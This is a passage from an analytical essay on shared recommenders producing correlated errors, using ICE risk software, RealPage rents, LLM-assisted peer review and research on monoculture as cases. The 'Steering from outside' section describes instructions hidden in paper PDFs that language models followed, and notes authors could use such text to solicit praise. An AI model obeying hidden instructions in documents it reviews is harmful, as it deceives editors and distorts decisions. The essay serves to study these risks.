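The effect in New York was more extreme. In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders brought a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, against the local ICE office. According to the plaintiffs, the office released about 47% of the people it rated as low-risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. NYCLU's case summary, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, describes release as nearly eliminated. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted the plaintiffs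 a preliminary injunction in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the same case under another official's name.

The software probably did not cause the whole drop. The Trump administration had ordered broader immigration enforcement in January 2017, and the plaintiffs described the software as one part of a wider policy against release. If the release rate for low-risk people in New York had halved, as releases did in Hausman's data, it would have fallen to about 24%, not 3%. The comparison is rough, because the New York figures cover only low-risk people and a longer period, but it suggests that local managers were also pressuring officers in other ways.

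Hausman's method deals with part of this problem, because political pressure that had been building since January would not by itself make releases drop suddenly when the software changed. It is harder to rule out that officers took the change as a sign of what management wanted. Management's wishes were clear once the software never recommended release, and the supervisors' stricter behavior fits that reading. Restoring the old recommendation would help a lot if officers had relied on the software's risk assessment, but much less if they had treated its recommendations as announcements of policy.

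Records and litigation exposed the dependence. An individual detainee could see only that an officer had decided to detain him, which was not unusual. The NYCLU requested the agency's data in July 2018 and had to sue to get it. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official later revealed that the agency had kept using the tool after a court ordered it to stop. The reporter Tommy Nguyen writes that the eventual settlement secured the right to a fair release assessment for people the office arrests.

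### How much one setting can change

The benefit office example shows how much power such a setting gives whoever controls it. Suppose half of all claims deserve a grant, and managers secretly set the program to recommend refusal every time. Reviewers still follow it on 70% of claims and judge the rest on their own. The table compares the original program with the altered one.

| | Honest program | Program that always recommends refusal |
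|---|---|---|
| Claims that one reviewer grants | 50% | 15% |
| Deserving claims that one reviewer refuses | 13% | 76% |
| Deserving claims that a majority of nine refuses | 9.6% | 96% |
| Odds that five unanimous refusals are right | 26 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

The managers have not given anyone an order. Each refusal carries the name of a reviewer who was free to decide otherwise and who could probably find reasons in the file to defend it. A written instruction to refuse everyone would be easier to discover and to challenge in court, and some reviewers would object to it.

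A drop from 50% to 15% would attract attention, but the managers could alter the recommendations only for seasonal workers. If those workers filed a tenth of all claims, the office's overall grant rate would fall from 50% to 46.5%, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. Someone who steers the program can choose who bears its errors, which would otherwise fall wherever it happened to misread the files.

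In the last row of the table, the program always recommends refusal, so its recommendation provides no information about the claim. Its influence on the reviewers makes their refusals less informative too, and only the few grants keep their value as evidence. A supervisor who reviews these decisions later, knowing that the program used to be reliable, would still treat five refusals as strong evidence.

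The same method works with subtler tools than a missing option, such as the persuasive advisers with hidden goals in Sabour's experiment.

### Rent recommendations to competing landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords each day. A property manager can accept the recommended rent or override it. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords and enabled them to compete less.

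This case differs from the others because the recommendations could be correct and still do harm. Suppose two similar buildings each have 100 apartments, all rented at $1,000 a month, and the software advises both to charge 5% more. If only one building raises its rent, it loses eight tenants to cheaper places nearby. If both do, tenants have fewer alternatives, and each building loses only two.

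| What the two landlords do | Rent in this building | Apartments rented | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither raises the rent | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Only this landlord does | $1,050 | 92 | $96,600 |
| Both do | $1,050 | 98 | $102,900 |

A landlord should reject the recommended increase if she expects her competitor to keep the old rent. If she expects the competitor to raise the rent, she should accept, because her building is already full and keeping her rent low gains her nothing. With these numbers, the increase pays if the competitor has more than about a 0.54 probability of following the recommendation.

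In the benefit office, the right decision on a claim is fixed before anyone reads the file, so a bad recommendation stays wrong however many people follow it. But the best rent depends on what competitors charge, so a recommender with enough followers can make its own advice correct. Auditors who judged the software by whether it improved landlords' incomes would rate it well, even though tenants would pay 5% more and four apartments would stand empty.

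The size of the effect therefore depends on how closely landlords follow the recommendations, which is disputed. Former RealPage employees told journalists in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggested rents. The company replied that such claims greatly exaggerated the acceptance rate and that its customers set their own prices. After the federal settlement, its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the software helped operators make "informed, independent decisions", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

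Neither side's account of acceptance would settle the question. As in the benefit office, a decision can match the recommendation without being influenced by it. A manager who overrides the recommendation may also still be influenced by it. For example, a manager who would have charged $1,600 might see a recommendation of $1,650 and charge $1,640, which overrides the software but adopts 80% of the increase. Rents in a city can also rise together because more people are moving there.

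Tenants could not easily notice this, since each saw only the rent for their own apartment and perhaps a few others. Journalists drew attention to the software in 2022, and renters, states and the federal government later filed lawsuits.

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the agreement, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend a particular rent and must stop training its software on data from active leases, a distinction the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) drew in its explanation to the court. RealPage also agreed to stop surveying the market for such information, according to ProPublica. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*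 (2026).

Renters had sued separately, claiming that dozens of corporate landlords had used the software to fix rents (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved settlements worth almost $360 million. Other cases continue. A group of states argued that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage did not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia was due to try its case in March 2027, but a judge has canceled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

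These cases settled, so they did not establish whether the software raised rents or by how much. The federal agreement restricts the data RealPage can feed into its software, but competing landlords can still use the same product. The agreement should end most of the coordination if it came mainly from confidential data, but some could remain if it came partly from many landlords following one algorithm.

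### Language models in peer review

Academic conferences decide which papers to accept by sending each one to experts, usually three or more, who review and score it. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews. Like the office's panel, the system is valuable because different people notice different problems. Many reviewers now use language models, and many of those reviewers probably use the same few models.

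Estimates of how many reviews are AI-written depend heavily on the detector. Pangram, a company that sells one, analyzed the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated and more than half as having some AI involvement. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on hundreds of thousands of reviews and measured how often two reviews of the same paper raised the same problem. The table gives the results for ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS.

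| Conference | Reviews flagged by MELD | Reviews flagged by GigaCheck | Overlap between two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| ICML 2025 | 35.5% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% | 21.3% |

Experts wrote the ICLR 2027 reviews in the fall of 2026. The AI-text detector MELD flagged almost four times as many of them as GigaCheck, another detector. MELD also flagged 39.5% of a set of human reviews that a language model had only polished, so a flag does not show that a model formed the opinions. GigaCheck flagged only 7.7% of the same set but missed about a third of reviews that various models had written from scratch.

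To measure overlap, Gusev had a language model list the criticisms in each review and group those about the same problem. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. Three other language models mostly agreed with the groupings, but no human checked them.

On this measure, overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% to 21.3% in a single year. Two flagged reviews of the same paper also overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 4.5 percentage points in 2026 and 2027. Gusev tested whether style alone explained the higher overlap by having a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their arguments. This raised the overlap by less than one percentage point. He also found that among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores did not overlap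 more than the rest, except by a negligible amount in one year.

The comparison is imperfect because reviewers chose whether to use AI, and because overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers reword criticisms from a language model, which no text detector would catch. Changes unrelated to AI could also have caused the rise.

As in the benefit office, the risk comes from pairs of reviewers who both follow the same source, and in the ICLR data such pairs quickly became more common. Between 2025 and 2027, the share of reviews that MELD flagged rose about 3.5-fold, but the share of pairs in which it flagged both reviews rose about 11-fold, from 3.6% to 40.4%.

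*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with papers in the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. But an AI and a human overlapped about as little as two humans did, so replacing one human on a panel with an AI barely reduced the panel's diversity. Diversity would fall much more if several reviewers of the same conference paper each asked a language model for ideas.

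So far the loss at ICLR is moderate. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems in 2027, down from 6.12 the year before. More overlap isn't necessarily bad, because both reviewers should mention a serious flaw, and AI may help them find it. Gusev did not check which of the shared criticisms were wrong, so they can't be counted as correlated errors.

### Whether the scores have become correlated

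The correlation that matters most for acceptance decisions is between the errors in different reviewers' scores when the reviewers use AI. None of these studies measured it, or even the correlation between the scores themselves. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that review papers by themselves. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had two language models from different companies score 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same papers. Part of any such correlation reflects real differences in quality between papers. The result also describes what could happen if reviewers let a model choose the score, which many may not do.

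*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at ICML 2026. The conference banned reviewers from using language models for some papers. For others, a permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers moved a random tenth to the ban. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%.

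The correlation between reviewers' scores could have changed even though the averages were nearly equal, but the spread of the papers' average scores hints that it did not increase. If the permissive policy had made reviewers of the same paper agree more closely, fewer of their individual differences would have canceled out, and the papers' average scores would have been more spread out. Their standard deviation was slightly lower under the permissive policy, at 0.72 compared with 0.74 under the ban.

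This is weak evidence, because it depends on the assumption that individual scores varied equally under both policies. The policies also differed less in practice than in their rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a conference where reviewers openly delegate their judgment.

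A shared model could also push all scores in the same direction. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.25 points higher than other reviews for human-written papers, and 0.63 points higher for papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, and the ICML trial, which assigned the policy at random, found no such increase. But that trial tested permission for limited use, so it does not rule out a bias among reviewers who rely on AI more heavily.

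### Steering from outside

The ICML organizers also hid an instruction in each paper's PDF to catch reviewers who broke the ban. The instruction told a language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000, in its output. Both phrases turned up in around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, and in around 2.9% of those written under the permissive policy, where the same test carried no penalty. The organizers rejected 497 papers by reviewers they caught breaking the ban.

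In each of those reviews, a language model had followed a hidden instruction when producing text that an expert then submitted as their own. The organizers used hidden instructions to insert harmless phrases, but an author could use them to ask for praise. ICML forbids authors from hiding such instructions.

Authors may be able to raise their scores without a hidden instruction. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers with an AI-written review of each and asked it to rewrite them for a higher score. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, although most of the changes were stylistic and some added invented results. An author with three independent expert reviewers has to guess what each one likes, but if all three reviewers rely on the same model, the author can test drafts on that model before submitting.

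## One shared recommender or several

If reviewers who all consult one model make a weak panel, one possible remedy is to use several models. Competing employers could buy from different vendors, and an office could run two programs instead of one. This makes sense if sharing a recommender does more harm than good and if different products make different mistakes. Whether the first condition holds depends on the setting, and measurements on AI models cast doubt on the second.

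### What an institution gains by sharing

Claimants at the benefit office do not choose their reviewers. Two unaided reviewers would reach different decisions on 32% of claims, so for many claimants the result depends on who gets the file. If both reviewers consult the program at a follow rate of 0.7, they differ on only about 14% of claims. Sharing the program therefore helps the office treat like cases alike, which is a large part of what people expect from a public office.

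In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that institutions badly underestimate noise, their term for unwanted variation between judgments. At one insurance company they describe, executives expected two underwriters to price the same risk about 10% apart, but the median gap was 55%.

Their argument also implies that the wisdom of crowds applies only when people judge the same case. The errors of a strict reviewer and a lenient one can cancel if they judge a claim together, but not if each has a separate pile, because the strict one then wrongly refuses some people and the lenient one wrongly pays others. For numerical judgments, the average squared error is bias² + noise², so noise adds to error even when the average judgment is exactly right. An office that gives each file to one reviewer has no panel for a shared program to weaken, so sharing the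 program cuts its wrong decisions from 20% to 13%.

A common system may also be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect when it comes from one algorithm than from many interacting ones. Suppose nine offices use nine different programs, and one program misreads seasonal workers. Across all nine offices, about 14% of decisions on seasonal workers are wrong, close to the usual 13%. If all nine offices use the faulty program, the figure is 76%. An auditor who knew the right answers would see the problem at once. One correction would fix it everywhere, but until then the fault would harm nine times as many people.

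### Two firms and one ranking

Warnings about monoculture usually rely on an analogy to farming, where a single crop does well until a new disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a new disease. They modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same errors, whereas their own evaluators make errors independently. The firms hire in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

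The problem appears in a simplified version of the model with one outstanding candidate and several equally ordinary ones. A private ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time, and the algorithm puts her first 90% of the time. Each puts her last otherwise. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, calculated before the firm knows whether it will choose first.

| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
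|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluators | 48% | 44% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 48% if both had kept their own evaluators. The chance that neither hires her rises from 4% to 10%, because both firms pass her over when their shared ranking puts her last, whereas with separate rankings the second firm could still find her after the first overlooked her.

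Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate private rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm hiring second would therefore rather have a fresh ranking than take the next name on the list its rival used. The second condition is that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

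The proof finds the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluators. The firm would prefer its evaluators if the algorithm were no more accurate than they are, and would prefer the algorithm if it were nearly perfect, so the indifference point lies in between. In the example, it is 88.9%. At that point, adopting the algorithm gives the firm the same result as keeping its evaluators against a rival that uses the more accurate algorithm, which is worse than keeping them against a rival with equally accurate evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, adopting it is the best choice for each firm, but both end up worse off than if both had kept their evaluators. In the example, the firms lose by sharing the algorithm until its accuracy reaches 96%.

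*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) generalizes the model and finds that self-interested firms can lose at most half of the best possible total. It concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Half would be a large loss, but it is the worst case, and the loss in the example is only about 6%. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that overall welfare can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the algorithm's output instead of simply following it. For example, a firm that expects every rival to pursue the top-ranked candidate might approach someone further down the list.

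### Rejected by everyone

If the shared algorithm wrongly ranks a candidate last, she loses her chance at both firms. Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues call this pattern *outcome homogenization*. In 2022 they proposed measuring it as the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A ratio of 1 means people are rejected everywhere no more often than chance would predict.

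Suppose five employers share a program and make errors at the same rates as the benefit office's reviewers. One good applicant in 39 would receive five wrongful rejections, compared with one in 27,000 if the employers' errors were independent, a ratio of about 680. This ratio is hard to interpret without the rejection rate. If five employers each reject 90% of all applicants, 59% of applicants would receive five rejections even if the decisions were independent, so the ratio could not exceed about 1.5 even if all five employers rejected the same people.

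Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary rejections become a serious moral problem when a whole sector uses one algorithm, because its arbitrary rule shuts the same people out of most of the available jobs. A single employer who turns people away on a whim does each of them limited harm, because other employers have different whims. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* takes up a related idea from the philosopher John Broome, that people have a weighty complaint if it was "never on the cards" that they would receive a good to which they had a claim.

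Hedden and Raghavan think the objection mostly fails for jobs. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and sharing changes only which ten. With separate algorithms, a candidate could be second on all 90 lists and still lose every job. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, any given group of ten is as likely to be left out under a shared algorithm as under separate ones. A shared algorithm can also include a random element that affects candidates' chances.

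Hedden and Raghavan's reply depends on the number of places being fixed. They accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would be more likely to find a job when the algorithms differed. They answer that this assumes there are more jobs under separate algorithms, which is a fair point about employment. But the benefit office uses a threshold, since granting one claim doesn't use up another claimant's place. The original objection therefore still holds there, because a fault in a program shared by many such offices increases the number of people whom all of them refuse.

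### Why applicants might prefer a common algorithm

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg built a model of a job market in which sharing has both advantages and disadvantages. Every applicant has a true value, which firms estimate with some error. Under monoculture, all firms get the same estimate of each applicant, while under *polyculture*, each firm makes an independent error. Applicants have preferences among firms, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches.

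Firms do worse as a group with the common algorithm, and with many firms the loss can be much larger than in the two-firm model. If large errors are rare enough, firms in a big market that evaluate applicants independently hire almost only the best ones, even when each firm's judgment is poor. A strong applicant whom one firm underrates can try many others. A weak applicant also has many chances of being overrated, but the errors are seldom large enough for them to displace a strong applicant.

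Applicants, however, do better on average with the common algorithm. The same number find work, but the applicants one firm wants are also wanted by others, so they can choose among offers. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and Ana and Ben are each equally likely to prefer either firm. If both firms rank Ana first, she always gets her first choice, and the other firm hires Ben, who gets his first choice half the time. If each firm ranks a different applicant first, Ana and Ben get one offer each, and each gets their first choice only half the time.

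The model also predicts that a common algorithm reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications. An additional application gives them another chance of a favorable error only if the firm uses its own judgment instead of the same algorithm.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions by having language models rate real résumés against real job descriptions and simulating the resulting markets. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. But of the markets that used language models, the one with a single shared model was the worst at hiring the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

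Firms did best when they used recent models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than the errors of randomly chosen models, but the models were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more.

Using different models did little to help people whom all the firms rejected. In another simulation, each of 20 firms used a different language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit for the job, but the gap also suggests that the models ranked applicants similarly.

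### Whether different models make different mistakes

Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether different models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies.

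In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Faulty test questions may explain part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors.

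Newer models also make correlated errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46 on the easy tests and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder one.

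Chen also warns that an average over pairs can hide the worst cases. In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 math problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or about 5%. A statistical model built from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct one on those 17 problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

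In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. This comparison favors the single model because the researchers identified it only after marking the answers. An institution choosing in advance might pick a worse one.

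Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More elaborate methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. On three sets of questions, the panel's effective number of votes was between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, so people's errors were also correlated, but considerably less.

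### Three models, 568 forecasts and a human crowd

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* asks whether AI models share forecasting errors and whether those errors have spread to people. Theodor Spiro, who published it in May 2026, used questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a community prediction. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that did not happen has an error of 0.7.

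The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their training data may have included some of the outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. The average correlation was then 0.78.

Spiro overstates the models' similarity in concluding that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise, because this measure of error includes surprise. When something unexpected happens, every reasonable forecaster has a large error in the same direction, even if their methods have nothing in common. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro's figures imply that the models often disagreed, since the gap between two models' forecasts had a standard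 deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. For comparison, the study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from earlier research, but individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions would be a better benchmark. Even so, averaging the three models would help only a little, because at an error correlation of 0.77 they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onward. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers (r = 0.20). But people learn more as time passes, so their forecasts also move toward the truth, and the models' answers are often close to the truth. To separate the two effects, Spiro fitted this equation:

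change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The pull of the truth, β₁, was 0.061 and statistically significant. The pull of the models, β₂, was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models' forecast had been 10 points above the community's, the community would have moved about 0.2 points toward it, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points toward it.

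This is weak evidence that AI left the forecasters unaffected. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their average squared error (Brier score) was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. Nor could anyone have consulted GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2023, because they came out about a year later or more. At most, the test could have picked up the influence of earlier models with similar biases.

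Spiro also compared the community's biases with the models' across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two closely matched (r = 0.87). Afterward the resemblance disappeared (r = −0.28), the opposite of what one would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, a person who consults a model to check a biased judgment may get an answer with the same bias. But each correlation is based on only five points, and the post-launch point for technology comes from just eight questions. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

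### What a second program would add

Suppose the benefit office buys a second program that is also right on 90% of claims. If the correlation between the two programs' errors is ρ, both are wrong on this share of claims:

P(both wrong) = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The table shows the results for correlations in the range researchers have measured, with complete independence and identical errors included for comparison. As before, the odds are for a claim that was equally likely to deserve a grant or a refusal.

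| Error correlation | Both programs wrong | Odds that a shared recommendation is right | First program's errors that the second exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 25 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 20 to 1 | 58% |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | 17 to 1 | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 9 to 1 | 0% |

Exposing half of the first program's errors helps if someone investigates the disagreements, but an office that treated the programs as independent would expect to catch nearly all of the errors. A less accurate human reviewer who judges the claim without seeing the recommendation can help more than the second program, because her agreement raised the odds to 36 to 1 in the earlier example.

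The formula also shows that the office can reduce shared errors by choosing a more accurate program, as well as by choosing a more different one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the formula to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They tested 15 models with public weights and read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

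In the benefit office, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the claims that both programs get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Choosing a second program that is right 95% of the time, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 2.9%. Accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so part of this reduction could disappear, but the correlation would have to rise to about 0.57 to cancel all of it. A buyer should therefore test candidates for the second program on the office's own claims, because a buyer can tell little from a different vendor's name about how accurate a program is or which claims it gets wrong.

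*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) offers some evidence for favoring models with different errors over accurate ones when combining forecasts. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for questions from a prediction market, and a statistical method learned from past questions how much weight to give each model. On 94 questions settled after the models' training, the learned weighting had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average (lower is better). It gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to models that were accurate.

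However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The simple average scored worse than that and the learned weighting barely better, so much of the improvement may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. But the learned weighting also separated true statements from false ones somewhat better than the simple average, which did no better than chance.

### How people respond to several advisers

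A reviewer who sees several recommendations still has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people recruited online. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

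Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy either.

Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect. The table shows how often participants with three advisers kept a correct first answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

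| Task | Advisers split two to one | Advisers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

With five advisers, a single dissenter made participants noticeably less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. A three-to-two split left them less confident and no more accurate than before reading the advice.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. But the three or five advisers were all decision trees, simple models that Tsuchiya and Baba had trained on samples of the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o had written all of their explanations, so participants were not seeing separate sources. Language models from different companies would look even more like separate sources. If the benefit office showed its reviewers three such models side by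 side, the follow rate could rise on claims that all three get wrong.

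## How an institution can detect the dependence

An office can't tell how much its staff rely on a program just from how often they accept its recommendations, which is probably the first thing it will check. Accurate people and accurate programs agree anyway. In the benefit office, decisions match the recommendation on 92% of claims. Another office with simpler claims, where the reviewers and the program are each right 96% of the time, would have the same match rate even if its reviewers never looked at the recommendation.

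*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people's decisions agreed with an algorithm's scores without being much influenced by them. Admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which predicted the applicant's chance of admission. The officers admitted applicants with higher scores more often, just as they would if they were following the scores. But when the researchers randomly varied which of two scores the officers saw for an applicant, showing the higher one made little or no difference to their decisions. The models behind the scores were trained on the university's past decisions, so they tended to give higher scores to applicants the officers would have favored anyway.

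Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that government agencies should audit both the accuracy of their AI tools and how examiners use them. The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest. The weaker ones use records many offices already keep, but the strongest require changing what some reviewers see.

### Too little disagreement

An office that sends the same claim to several reviewers can count how often they disagree. If three reviewers err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that they are not unanimous is

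1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

An institution can compare how often its reviewers disagree with how often they would disagree if their errors were independent. For example, three reviewers in a benefit office share a program, and each is right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would split on about 34% of yes-or-no claims, but they split on only 21%.

Sasahara and colleagues call this kind of shortfall a *dissent deficit*. They count a panel as split only if each side has at least two votes, so their measure needs a panel of at least four people. If all nine reviewers decided each claim, the office would see such a split on 16% of claims, compared with the 33% expected if the reviewers decided independently.

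With three equally accurate reviewers, the deficit also reveals the error correlation:

ρ = 1 − (observed split rate / expected split rate) = 1 − 0.207/0.339 = 0.39

This is the same 0.39 as before, calculated without knowing which decisions were wrong. The office still needs to estimate how accurate its reviewers are, which it can do from a sample of claims whose correct answers it knows. That estimate has to be accurate. If the reviewers were really right 92% of the time, independent reviewers would split on only 22% of claims, and an observed rate of 21% would suggest almost no correlation.

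The expected rate also differs from the rate before the program arrived, because the program makes reviewers more accurate. Three unaided reviewers split on 48% of claims. Greater accuracy alone would lower the rate to 34%, and only the further drop to 21% comes from shared errors. A manager who attributed the whole fall to lost independence would mistake part of the gain in accuracy for dependence.

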